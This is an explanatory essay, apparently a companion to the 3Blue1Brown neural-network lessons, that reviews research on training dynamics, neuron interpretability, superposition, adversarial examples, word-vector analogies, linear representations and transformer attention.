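The valley picture is still a fair description of where a training run stays. According to *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025), the loss landscape usually curves more sharply along a path away from a minimum, and mini-batch noise then pushes the parameters back toward the minimum.

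### Steps that bounce

Unlike a ball, which loses energy and settles, gradient descent often keeps bouncing. In a bowl with curvature S, each step with learning rate η multiplies the displacement from the bottom by 1 − ηS. If S is greater than 2/η, the parameters jump to the opposite side and land farther away each time. One would therefore expect training either to stay well below this threshold or to diverge.

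*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024) instead describes parameters that oscillate along the most sharply curved directions without diverging, while the sharpness, the greatest curvature in any direction, stays near 2/η. Researchers call this the edge of stability. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) reproduces experiments in which three different architectures reached it on an image-classification task. The loss can spike along the way, and as *Edge Flow* (2026) points out, the standard mathematical guarantee that each step lowers the loss no longer applies.

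The two-weight network shows why training doesn't diverge. Starting from (2, 3), a learning rate of 0.01 leads smoothly to about (1.76, 2.84), where the loss is zero and the sharpness is 22.4. With a learning rate of 0.095, training can't settle there because the sharpness exceeds 2/η, which is 21.1. The first step overshoots and raises the loss to 1.57. The weights then jump back and forth across the curve of minima while drifting along it, and come to rest near (1.98, 2.52), where the sharpness is 20.6. The learning rate here determines which minimum training reaches, in addition to the tradeoff between speed and overshooting that the lesson describes.

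Simon and colleagues conclude that for gradient descent on the full dataset, the learning rate acts roughly like a curvature penalty added to a smooth descent. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) derives that smooth average path, but only in a limiting case. The theory for mini-batches and for methods like Adam is less complete.

### Which low-loss solution training reaches

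Training produces parameters that lower the loss, as a student may conclude from the lessons, but many different settings lower it equally well, and the starting point helps determine which one training reaches. In the two-weight network, w2² − w1² hardly changes when the steps are small. It is 5 at (2, 3) and 4.998 after one step with a learning rate of 0.01. Training from (2, 3) therefore ends at (1.76, 2.84), while training from (3, 2) ends at (2.84, 1.76). Simon and colleagues trace such nearly constant quantities to the symmetries of a network and describe similar ones for attention layers.

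All the minima of the two-weight network compute the same function, so its outputs are the same whichever one training finds. In a large network, two solutions with the same training loss may behave differently on new inputs, so predicting that behavior requires knowing which one training tends to find. Networks often learn simpler functions before more complex ones, and Simon and colleagues cite evidence that small initial weights and greater depth strengthen this tendency.

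A simple rule isn't necessarily correct, however. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as compression, in which a more complex rule is justified only if it improves the predictions enough to offset its added complexity. With little data, a simple shortcut that happens to fit may be the better choice by this measure. Their theory predicts that networks switch to more complex features as the amount of data grows, and on a partly synthetic benchmark their networks switched in the predicted order.

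## The edges-to-shapes account of layers and what trained networks learn

Knowing that gradient descent lowers the loss doesn't explain what the hidden layers compute. In the first digit lesson, 3Blue1Brown points out that people recognize a 9 as a loop above a line, and that a loop is made of short edges. So perhaps neurons in the first hidden layer respond to edges and those in the second to loops and long lines. The output layer would then only have to match combinations of loops and lines to digits.

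The lesson also shows how a single neuron could detect an edge. If the middle row of a 3 × 3 pixel patch has weights of 1 and the other pixels have weights of 0, a bright line along that row gives a total of 3, but so does a patch that is bright all over. With weights of −0.5 in the rows above and below, the line still gives 3, but the bright patch gives 3 − 6 × 0.5 = 0. A bias of −2 changes these totals to 1 and −2, which the sigmoid turns into 0.73 and 0.12.

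This shows that suitable weights exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. 3Blue1Brown calls the edges-to-shapes account a hope and leaves for later whether the network really works this way.

### What the digit network learned

The follow-up lesson shows that the trained network does not learn to detect edges at all. When 3Blue1Brown displays the weights of a neuron in the first hidden layer as a 28 × 28 image, they look almost random, with a few loose blobs and no clear edges. The network still reaches 96 percent accuracy, and changes to the hidden layers can raise this to about 98 percent. High accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a network recognizes digits the way a person does.

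One reason is that the network is fully connected, meaning that each neuron has a separate weight for every value in the previous layer. This design doesn't encode which pixels are neighbors. If someone scrambled the 784 pixels of every image in the same way, people could no longer read the digits, but the task would be exactly as hard for the network, because scrambling the first layer's weights to match gives identical sums. The weights start out random, so training is just as likely to begin from the scrambled weights as from the original ones. An edge is a pattern of adjacent pixels, and this architecture doesn't favor it over any other pattern that separates the digits equally well.

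Because the network has separate weights for every pixel, it also can't apply a pattern learned in one part of the image to another. It has trouble recognizing digits that are too large, too small or off-center. A student using the first lesson's demo may not notice this, because the program centers and resizes each drawing before passing it to the network.

The network's confident "5" for random noise has a different cause. Nearly all the training images have one clear label and none are noise, so training gave the network little incentive to express doubt. 3Blue1Brown says the cost "never gave it an incentive to be anything but utterly confident." This is slightly too strong, because squared-error cost is lower for an uncertain output when labels conflict. If half of the people who wrote an ambiguous shape meant a 4 and half meant a 9, outputs of 0.5 for each would give an average cost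 of 0.5, while full confidence in either would give an average cost of 1.

### How to visualize what a neuron responds to

Convolutional networks, which 3Blue1Brown recommends as a next step, remove the first problem. Each neuron has a small grid of weights, perhaps 5 × 5, and the program applies the same grid at every position in the image. The design therefore takes into account which pixels are neighbors, and an edge detector learned in one place works everywhere.

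The best-studied example is InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, an image classifier from the mid-2010s. Its developers trained it on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, examined it by generating images that make a chosen neuron respond strongly. The basic method is gradient descent in reverse, applied to the image instead of the weights:

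1. Choose a neuron and keep all the network's parameters fixed.
2. Start with an image of random noise and run the network on it.
3. Use backpropagation to find the derivative of the neuron's value with respect to every pixel.
4. Change each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the neuron's value, and repeat from the new image.

For the edge detector above, each pixel's derivative is proportional to its weight. The middle row gets brighter and the rows around it get darker, so the result is a picture of the weights. Neurons in deeper layers have weights on other neurons instead of pixels, and the method shows something about them that is hard to see from their weights.

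In practice these four steps mostly produce fine-grained noise that strongly activates the neuron but never occurs in photographs. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert therefore shift the image by up to 16 pixels before each optimization step, rescale it by up to 5 percent, rotate it by up to 5 degrees and shift it again by up to 8 pixels. The neuron then stops responding to noise that depends on exact pixel positions but still responds to a curve. They also represent the image by its frequencies and by uncorrelated colors, which keeps fine patterns from dominating, and they take 2,560 optimization steps.

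A single image can still mislead. For one neuron, the method produced what looked like the tops of dogs' heads, with eyes. When the researchers generated several images at once and rewarded differences between them, some had no eyes, which suggested that the neuron mostly responds to fur texture. Photographs from the dataset supported this, including one of a spoon with the color and texture of dog fur.

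### Curve detectors and the circuit behind them

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) opened the Circuits thread, a series of Distill articles that studied InceptionV1 neuron by neuron. Researchers already agreed that early layers of image networks contain edge detectors, but many doubted that later neurons correspond to anything people could name. The series therefore began with curves, which are only slightly more complex than edges.

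*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) tests one of these neurons, 3b:379. Images generated to excite it always contain curves, and it is active in only 11 percent of cases across the dataset. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing the neuron's values, and the images that excited it most were reliably curves. But weak responses are far more common, and Cammarata noticed no curve in many of those images. When responses are weighted by strength, clear and imperfect curves account for 55 percent of the total. The article attributes the rest to subtle curves that the labeling missed and to misfires on noisy images.

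The neuron responded even more strongly to simple drawings of curves, up to 24 standard deviations above its average. But barely perceptible changes to a drawing could shift the response by several standard deviations, so even a well-understood detector is fragile.

The weights show how the detector works. The layer before it contains simpler curve detectors, and 3b:379 and its relatives each connect to every one of them through a 5 × 5 grid of weights. For an earlier detector with a similar orientation, the positive weights lie along the curve, so the later neuron adds up evidence for a curve at each point. The weights for earlier detectors with the opposite orientation are negative at the same points.

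*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) checks this explanation by using its core ideas to build a network from scratch. The artificial curve neurons respond much like the real ones across a range of sizes and orientations. This match is stronger evidence than a picture, because a network built from an explanation that left out an essential step would probably behave differently.

Later layers combine larger parts. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) shows that a car neuron responds to windows above wheels. For dog heads, Olah and colleagues found separate pathways for heads facing left and right. Each pathway inhibits the other, and later neurons respond to heads facing either way. A network that detected eyes, fur and snouts in any arrangement would have been easier to build. The first lesson's account is close to correct for these layers, even though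 nobody programmed the network to detect wheels or snouts.

These findings come from one older network. Olah and colleagues also saw curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, but they describe their evidence that the same features form across models as anecdotal. *From Colors to Classes* (2025) examined vision transformers, which can combine information from the whole image in the first layer and could in principle learn complex features there. It found that these models still tend to represent colors and textures in early layers and objects in late ones, so the order from simple to complex doesn't depend on convolution.

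### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

In the first lesson, each hidden neuron has one meaning, but many neurons in InceptionV1 have several. Olah and colleagues call these neurons polysemantic. Neuron 4e:55, for example, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The generated images contain whiskers and eyes, furry legs or shiny car fronts, with no sign of a subtle visual feature that cats and cars share.

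Neurons with several meanings make circuits much harder to read. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships. The network also seems to create such neurons even when it has cleaner ones available. The layer after the car neuron spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, rather than keeping a pure car detector. Olah and colleagues explain this by superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions.

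The same problem arises in language models. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites a 2020 study of a small language model in which neurons responded to 3.6 identifiable patterns on average.

If a feature is spread over many neurons, researchers may do better to look for directions in the layer's vector space. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) does this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's values as a longer list of features, most of them zero for any given image. An earlier survey of individual curve neurons had gaps at some orientations, which made it look as if the network lacked those detectors. The autoencoder found additional curve detectors that fill gaps. It also split some polysemantic neurons into features with clearer meanings.

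### Shape and texture

A network may contain a detector for dog heads and still base its answer mainly on fur. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether people and convolutional neural networks (CNNs) rely more on shape or texture. They made 1,280 images in which the two conflict, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant, and had people and four CNNs classify each image into one of 16 categories. Their experiments included 97 people in all.

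Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9 percent of the time. A standard network called ResNet-50 chose it 22.1 percent of the time, and GoogLeNet, the network from the Circuits thread, 31.2 percent. The researchers then trained ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet in which every photograph had the style of a random painting, so that texture no longer helped identify the object. This raised its share of shape answers to 81 percent, which shows that the architecture can learn to use shape, even though it relies mostly on texture when trained on ordinary photographs.

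The paper also shows that classifying ImageNet photographs requires little information about overall shape. A network limited to patches of 9 × 9 pixels had the correct category among its top five guesses for 70 percent of the photographs, compared with 92.9 percent for ResNet-50. On the images with painted styles, it reached only 10 percent.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues dispute the original conclusion in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025). They point out that the added texture often included color and pieces of shape, and that it filled the background as well as the object, which gave texture an advantage. The people in the original experiment also answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them toward shape.

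Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time, instead of setting shape against texture, and measured how much accuracy remained. They cut images into a grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt shape, or smoothed away fine detail to reduce texture. Twenty people and 12 networks classified versions of 800 photographs. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original images.

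| | Shuffled 3 × 3 grid | Shuffled 6 × 6 grid | Reduced texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 |
| CLIP, a vision transformer trained with images and text | 96 | 76 | 95 |

The coarse shuffle mainly destroys the overall outline, while the fine shuffle also breaks up parts such as ears and wheels. Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks rely mostly on local shape and that better training reduces this reliance.

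The comparison with texture is less clear than these numbers make it seem, because by the paper's own measures smoothing leaves about half of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle leaves less than a fifth of the shape. If smoothing had removed texture as thoroughly as the shuffle removed shape, the basic ResNet-50 might have lost far more than 20 percent of its accuracy. The experiment does show that local shape is important, which we would not expect if networks responded only to texture.

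The training data also affects which features a network uses. In the same study, networks trained on medical images relied more on color, and those trained on satellite and aerial images relied more on texture. There may be no general answer to what an image network learns, even for a fixed architecture.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input changed too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make a network give the wrong answer. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that these changes often contain patterns that are useful for classification but too subtle for people to see. It calls these patterns non-robust features because a tiny change to the image can reverse them. Many researchers had instead considered adversarial examples errors that better training would remove.

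Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories. They changed each training image slightly so that a standard network would assign it to a wrong category, then labeled it with that category. A dog might still look like a dog to a person but be labeled "cat." They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labeled ones.

When the wrong labels were random, the new network got 63.3 percent right, compared with 95.3 percent after normal training and 10 percent for guessing. In a stricter version, every category had its own fixed wrong label, so dogs were always labeled "cat." A network that learned only from what people can see would call every dog in the test a cat and score close to zero. The actual network scored 43.7 percent, so it must have learned a good deal from the invisible changes.

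Distill invited other researchers to test and criticize these results. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) collects six comments and reports several successful replications and no failed ones. In one comment, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) showed that faint traces of ordinary visible features account for at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy in his test of the version with random labels. He found no evidence of this effect in the version with fixed wrong labels.

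In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) built adversarial examples that fool one network without containing anything useful. He searched for changes that misled the target network but not ten others trained separately for the same task. In one set of tests, standard attacks also fooled a newly trained network 82.5 percent of the time, while his fooled it 1.7 percent of the time. He then repeated the experiment with fixed wrong labels. The network trained on standard attacks got 33.2 percent of ordinary test images right, but the one trained on his attacks got 2.8 percent, about as expected if it had learned only from visible content.

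The two sides disagreed less than the titles of their papers suggest. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original researchers say they never meant to deny that adversarial examples can be bugs. They argued that fixing bugs won't be enough if networks also use fragile but predictive patterns. Later work has kept both explanations. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) examines whether the non-robust patterns are as useful as natural features, while *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes attacks that use such patterns from "adversarial bugs," which exploit blind spots in a particular set of weights.

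A newer proposal links adversarial attacks to superposition, in which features share dimensions, so raising one also slightly raises others. For example, if 50 unrelated features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, raising each of them by 0.2 adds 50 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1 to the target. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this in small models that had to store up to 100 features in 20 dimensions. Models with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and training on adversarial examples reduced both superposition and vulnerability. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) makes a similar case.

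The evidence from real networks is weaker. Gorton and Lewis found that sparse autoencoders reconstruct the layers of a ResNet-18 more accurately if the network has been adversarially trained, which they take as a sign of less superposition. They could not directly change the superposition in a real network to see whether attacks became harder.

The dispute also bears on feature visualization. Researchers shift and rotate the image while generating it to suppress fine patterns, partly because these patterns resemble adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues argue that explanations designed to look meaningful to people can hide patterns the network relies on. A generated image may accurately show a curve that the network detects but leave out something else that affects the network's answers.

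### What the first lesson leaves a student believing

A student who watches only the first lesson learns correctly how a weighted sum can detect a pattern and why several layers might help. The hand-built curve network shows that such a design works. But the lesson shows a solution that a person could design, and the student may assume that training finds the same one. They would probably predict, wrongly, that the digit network's weights look like edges and that noise leaves all ten outputs low.

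For someone going into AI safety, expecting one neuron per concept is the more serious mistake. If they tried to stop InceptionV1 from recognizing cars by switching off the neurons that respond to cars in the layer after the car detector, they would also damage its ability to recognize dogs. If they searched that layer only for neurons that respond to cars and nothing else, they might conclude that it contains no information about cars.

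Students can correct the edges-to-shapes account in a few minutes with the drawing demo in the follow-up lesson. Clicking on a neuron in the first hidden layer displays its weights, so students can look for the edges themselves. 3Blue1Brown also suggests drawing a 3, slowly extending it into an 8, and working out which neurons make the answer change.

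## Word vectors and the king-minus-man example

A neuron with several unrelated meanings is hard to interpret, so researchers often look for meaning in directions instead. 3Blue1Brown introduces this idea in chapter 5 with vectors that stand for words.

### What the lesson shows

Sanderson and Sun describe the first step of a language model as "effectively a lookup table with no input from the surroundings." Training sets the embeddings in this table, so nobody chooses what each coordinate means. Even so, words with similar meanings tend to end up close together.

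The main idea of the lesson is that training tends to produce embeddings in which directions have meaning too. In the classic example, the step from "man" to "woman" is similar to the step from "king" to "queen":

king − man + woman ≈ queen

Someone who didn't know the word for a female monarch could calculate the left side and search for the nearest word. Sanderson says this only roughly works. In the model behind the animations, the vector for "queen" is a little farther off than the arithmetic suggests, presumably because people don't use "queen" only to mean a female king. He found that family relations illustrate the idea much better.

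The text version of the lesson calls the source of these vectors "a simple word-to-vector model," and Sanderson makes clear in the video that it isn't a transformer. The example is therefore evidence about an older and simpler kind of model, even though it appears in a lesson on transformers.

In a less famous test from the same lesson, Sanderson subtracts "cat" from "cats" and takes the dot product of the result with other nouns. Plural nouns consistently score higher than their singular forms, and the words "one", "two", "three" and "four" get increasing scores. This is better evidence for a meaningful direction than a single analogy, because it tests the direction on many words that weren't used to compute it.

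### How a program solves an analogy

Researchers write an analogy as "a is to a* as b is to b*", where b* is the word to find. *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* (Linzen, 2016) gives the standard procedure. A program calculates b − a + a* and picks the word in the vocabulary whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the result, leaving out the three input words.

The last condition is easy to miss, but it can change the answer. If the vectors are king (3, 1), man (1, 1), woman (1, 1.5) and queen (3, 2.5), then king − man + woman is (3, 1.5).

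| Word | Vector | Cosine with (3, 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| king | (3, 1) | 0.990 |
| queen | (3, 2.5) | 0.973 |
| man | (1, 1) | 0.949 |
| woman | (1, 1.5) | 0.868 |

The word nearest to "king" − "man" + "woman" is "king". The program returns "queen" only because it excludes "king" from the possible answers. Going from "man" to "woman" raises the second coordinate by 0.5, but going from "king" to "queen" raises it by 1.5. The increase from "man" to "woman" would have to be more than about 0.67 for the program to return "queen" without excluding "king".

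Real word vectors behave in much the same way. Linzen tested vectors from word2vec, a 2013 method that learns from which words occur near each other. When the input words were allowed as answers, the nearest word was b ("king" in the king example) in 93 percent of cases and a* ("woman") in another 5 percent. So on most analogies, a program that allowed the input words would return b, as in "king − man + woman ≈ king".

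### The gender-bias analogies

The exclusion also affects the analogy "man is to doctor as woman is to nurse", which people often cite as proof that word vectors absorb stereotypes. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) point out in *Fair is Better than Sensational* that the standard code cannot return "doctor", because "doctor" is one of the input words. They ran three such queries on word2vec vectors trained on Google News, with and without the exclusion.

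| Query | Input words excluded | Input words allowed |
|---|---|---|
| man is to doctor as woman is to … | gynecologist | doctor |
| he is to doctor as she is to … | nurse | doctor |
| man is to computer programmer as woman is to … | homemaker | computer programmer |

The right-hand column doesn't show that the vectors are unbiased, because without the restriction the program returns an input word for most analogies, including harmless ones. Its accuracy on a standard test set fell from 74 to 21 percent when the restriction was removed. Neither version of the procedure is a good test for bias. Nissim and colleagues agree that word vectors contain human biases and cite work that found them by other methods.

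They also examined a search method that Bolukbasi and colleagues designed in 2016 to find biased analogies. It looks for pairs of words whose difference points in the same direction as the difference between "man" and "woman". The two words in a pair may be at most 1.0 apart, and the search covers only the 50,000 most frequent words. For "doctor", this gives "midwife". With the full vocabulary, the answer is "gynecologist", which ranks 51,839th in frequency, just past the cutoff. Keeping the cutoff but changing the maximum distance to 0.8, 0.9 or 1.2 gives "doctors", "nurse" or "woman" respectively. But the settings don't explain everything, because with "he" and "she" in place of "man" and "woman", the method answered "nurse" with or without the original restrictions.

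Researchers can also find bias because they expect it. In the first version of a 2019 paper, Manzini and colleagues accidentally ran their queries backwards and still found stereotypes by looking through the top answers. They reported the analogy "black is to criminal as caucasian is to police", but the program had returned the reverse.

### How much the arithmetic contributes

Even with the exclusion, a correct answer doesn't show that the arithmetic worked. In the four-word example, "queen" is the nearest neighbor of "king", with a cosine of 0.931, so a program that ignored "man" and "woman" and just returned the nearest neighbor of "king" would also get the analogy right.

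Linzen measured how often this happens, using a standard set of analogies in 14 categories. In one set of word2vec vectors, the full procedure averaged 60 percent accuracy, while choosing the nearest neighbor of b averaged 24 percent. For plurals, the nearest neighbor was correct 70 percent of the time. Subtracting the step from a to a* instead of adding it still gave the right plural in 45 percent of cases.

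He also reversed the questions. If the procedure measured only whether the steps match, reversing them shouldn't matter. But accuracy fell from 90 to 53 percent for common capitals, and from 69 to 17 percent for US cities and their states. The drop for cities is understandable, because a state has many cities and no single step can lead to all of them. Countries and capitals match one to one, so their drop is harder to explain.

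Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, split the score into parts. Write o for the step from a to a*, and o* for the step from b to b*. Leaving aside the lengths of the vectors, the score of the correct answer is

(b + o) · b* = b · b* + o · b + o · o*

For the invented vectors, this is 12.75 = 11.5 + 0.5 + 0.75. The 11.5 comes from the similarity of "king" and "queen", and only the 0.75 depends on whether the two steps agree. In real word2vec vectors, the similarity between b and b* was also the largest part on average, and the agreement between the steps was usually much smaller.

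The invented example is misleading in one respect. Its two steps point in exactly the same direction, and the arithmetic fails because the first is too short. Fournier and colleagues found that real steps are about as long as the word vectors themselves, so the arithmetic fails because the steps point in directions that are too different. For grammatical endings, such as plurals, the average cosine between two steps was 0.295, an angle of about 73 degrees. For facts such as capitals it was 0.198, and for relations such as synonyms and antonyms it was 0.031.

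These numbers are low, but the average for steps between randomly chosen words was zero. A positive average could still come from something other than a shared relation. If the countries lie in one region of the space and the capitals in another, every step from a country to a capital points in roughly the same direction, even the wrong step from "France" to "Beijing". The researchers therefore measured how often two steps between correct pairs were more closely aligned than two steps between shuffled pairs, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

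Grammatical endings scored 0.851, so word2vec represents many of them with fairly consistent directions. Relations such as capitals and animal sounds scored only 0.559. For capitals, the vectors seem to show mainly which words are countries and which are capitals, and much less about which capital belongs to which country. Fournier and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop using the standard analogy test, although the regularities it was meant to detect are partly real. Developers still use the test, for example in *A New Pair of GloVes* (2025), which compares new and old versions of GloVe, another widely used set of word vectors.

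### Why analogies hold at all

Word2vec never receives any analogies during training, so it is surprising that the arithmetic works even roughly. The explanation begins with a quantity called pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words occur near each other with how often they would by chance:

PMI(w, c) = log [ p(w, c) / (p(w) p(c)) ]

Word2vec learns two vectors for each word, one for the word itself and one for its role as context. Its loss is lowest when the dot product of word w's own vector and word c's context vector equals the pair's pointwise mutual information (PMI) minus a constant. The vectors are therefore a compressed table of which words tend to appear near each other.

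Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*, used this to derive the arithmetic. They say that one pair of words paraphrases another if the same words tend to appear around both. If "king" and "woman" together paraphrase "man" and "queen", then

queen = king − man + woman + error

The error has three parts. One measures how inexact the paraphrase is. The other two measure whether the words in each pair occur together more or less often than independent words would, one overall and the other near each context word. In both of these, the contributions from the two pairs can partly cancel. In a small corpus, the total error was smallest for "queen", as the theory predicts.

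This also explains the lesson's caveat. If "queen" often appears in texts about chess or bees, where "king" and "woman" seldom appear together, the paraphrase is less exact and the error grows. But the proof does not show how large the error will be for a given analogy. Allen and Hospedales also assume, without proving it, that sums are preserved when word2vec compresses the full table into far fewer dimensions.

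Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) propose a more recent theory of why words match up this way. In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, they describe each word by a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or female, and assume that each attribute independently multiplies the chance of two words occurring together.

Suppose that a shared attribute multiplies this chance by 1.5 and a differing one by 0.5. The context word "his" is male and not royal. It then occurs near "man" 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times as often as chance, near "king" and near "woman" 0.75 times as often, and near "queen" 0.25 times as often. In the raw numbers the analogy fails, since king − man + woman gives 0.75 − 2.25 + 0.75 = −0.75 instead of 0.25. In logarithms it holds exactly:

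log 0.75 − log 2.25 + log 0.75 = log 0.25

The same is true for every other context word. Logarithms turn independent multiplications into additions, so each attribute adds a fixed amount and becomes a direction. This explains why vectors built from PMI solve analogies better than those built from the raw ratios, a result Korchinski and colleagues confirmed on Wikipedia text.

The theory also explains why analogies survive even when researchers remove from the corpus every co-occurrence of the word pairs that define them, such as "king" with "queen" and "man" with "woman". The direction for gender depends on how all the words in the vocabulary occur together, so removing a few pairs barely changes it. Real words don't have independent yes-or-no attributes, but the analogies in the model also survived when the researchers added random noise and removed most of the words.

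Both theories are compatible with the criticisms. They explain why approximately consistent directions should exist, and both Linzen and Fournier et al. show that the usual test exaggerates how consistent those directions are.

### From word vectors to language models

A transformer's input embeddings are the closest equivalent to word2vec vectors, because each token has one fixed vector. Fournier and colleagues applied their shuffling test to the input embeddings of GPT-2 and of BERT, a language model from Google.

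| | Endings (cat, cats) | Word formation (acceptable, unacceptable) | Facts (France, Paris) | Synonyms, antonyms and similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| GloVe | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| BERT input embeddings | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| GPT-2 input embeddings | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

GPT-2's embedding matrix scores barely above chance on factual analogies, possibly because the transformer's later layers can supply a capital when the context requires one, so the matrix doesn't need to encode it. Word2vec has no later layers and relies on its word vectors alone. A student who looks for country-to-capital arithmetic in GPT-2's embedding matrix probably won't find it.

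After the first layer, "king" no longer has a single vector, because attention adds information from the surrounding text. Researchers therefore look for directions that mean the same thing across many texts. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that models represent features as directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version, in which all features are directions, from a weak one, in which some are.

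There is plenty of evidence for the weak version, much of it from linear probes, which take the dot product of a model's internal vector with a direction learned from labeled examples. Probes work like the lesson's plural test but have a better way of choosing the direction. Lee and colleagues list studies that found directions for many properties, including the sentiment of movie reviews, the latitude and longitude of places, and the release dates of books.

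A probe shows only that the information is in the vector, and the model might not use it. Changing the vector and observing the output is a stronger test. Researchers found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and increasing it made the model write about the bridge.

A linear probe can fail because the researcher defined the feature wrongly, even when the model represents the information linearly. In one study, researchers trained probes on OthelloGPT, a small transformer trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes for black and white pieces were right only 62 to 75 percent of the time, which seemed to suggest that the board was not represented linearly. Accuracy reached 99 percent when the probes instead classified pieces as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent.

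The strong version has clear counterexamples. GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week as a circle, and three other models place numbers on a spiral when adding. On an evenly spaced circle, the step from Monday to Tuesday points almost opposite to the step from Thursday to Friday, with a cosine of −0.90. On this circle, the standard procedure would complete "Monday is to Tuesday as Thursday is to …" with "Wednesday" instead of "Friday". The relation is regular, but it is a rotation, which adding a fixed vector can't reproduce.

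*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) concludes that the strong version is almost certainly false for transformer language models, but that a direction is a useful approximation for many features. It also gives two reasons to expect such directions. Much of a transformer's computation is matrix multiplication, which can easily read and change a direction. The rescaling between layers also changes a vector's length, so information is better preserved in its direction.

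Lee and colleagues point out that two prominent mathematical arguments for the theory apply only to the final layer, just before the model calculates its scores for the next token, and don't justify claims about earlier layers. Even random directions are nearly perpendicular in so many dimensions, so the nearly perpendicular directions found for unrelated concepts are weaker support for the theory than some researchers had thought.

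Researchers disagree about what the linear representation hypothesis is. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) contrasts two common readings. Under the first, each feature has its own direction. Under the second, features must also add and scale, so that twice as much of a feature gives a vector twice as long. A direction for latitude may satisfy the first but not the second, because it encodes a coordinate rather than how strongly something is present. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes whether a model stores features linearly from whether a later layer can also read them linearly, which affects how many features fit. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same.

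For this reason, Lee and colleagues want every claim about linear features to specify the model, layer, feature definition and test data. Results can change a lot with any of these. GloVe vectors solved 75 percent of the analogies in one test but fewer than 30 percent in a larger one. In the language models GPT-J and OLMo 7B, researchers found linear representations for relations whose words often occur together, such as countries and capitals, but not for rarer ones, such as companies and their chief executives.

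Many tools in safety research are nevertheless built on the assumption that features are linear. These include probes, sparse autoencoders and steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's internal vectors to change its behavior. A researcher who wants to detect deception with a probe, for example, has to test it on the model and the kind of text they care about, even if a similar probe worked for sentiment or for deception in another model.

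## How attention is explained and what real attention heads do

After a transformer's first attention layer, the vector at "king" depends on the words before it. *Attention in transformers, step-by-step* (Sanderson and Sun, 2024), Chapter 6 of the 3Blue1Brown series, explains how. It gives the example of "tower", whose vector should move toward Paris and iron if the word before it is "Eiffel". In a harder example, a mystery novel breaks off at "Therefore the murderer was". The model predicts the next word from the last vector alone, so the vector that began as the embedding of "was" must by then contain the information that identifies the murderer.

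### The adjective example, step by step

The lesson's main example is the sentence "A fluffy blue creature roamed the verdant forest." It imagines an attention head that updates nouns according to the adjectives before them. The head's computation has seven steps:

1. Multiply the vector at each position by a matrix W_Q. The result is a much shorter vector, the query. At "creature", it stands for the question of whether any adjectives come before the word.
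2. Multiply each vector by a second matrix, W_K, to get a key of the same length. At "fluffy", the key marks the word as an adjective.
3. Take the dot product of each query with each key and divide it by √d_k, where d_k is the number of entries in a key. A high score means that the query and key match.
4. Replace every score between a query and a later position's key with minus infinity. This is called masking.
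5. Apply softmax to each query's scores, so that they become weights that add up to 1.
6. Multiply each original vector by a third matrix, W_V, to get a value, and add up the values according to the weights.
7. Add the result to the vector at the query's position.

If Q, K and V are grids with one row per token, a single formula covers steps 3, 5 and 6 for all positions:

softmax(QKᵀ/√d_k)V

The lesson draws the grid on its side, with one column per query, and writes KᵀQ. The numbers are the same.

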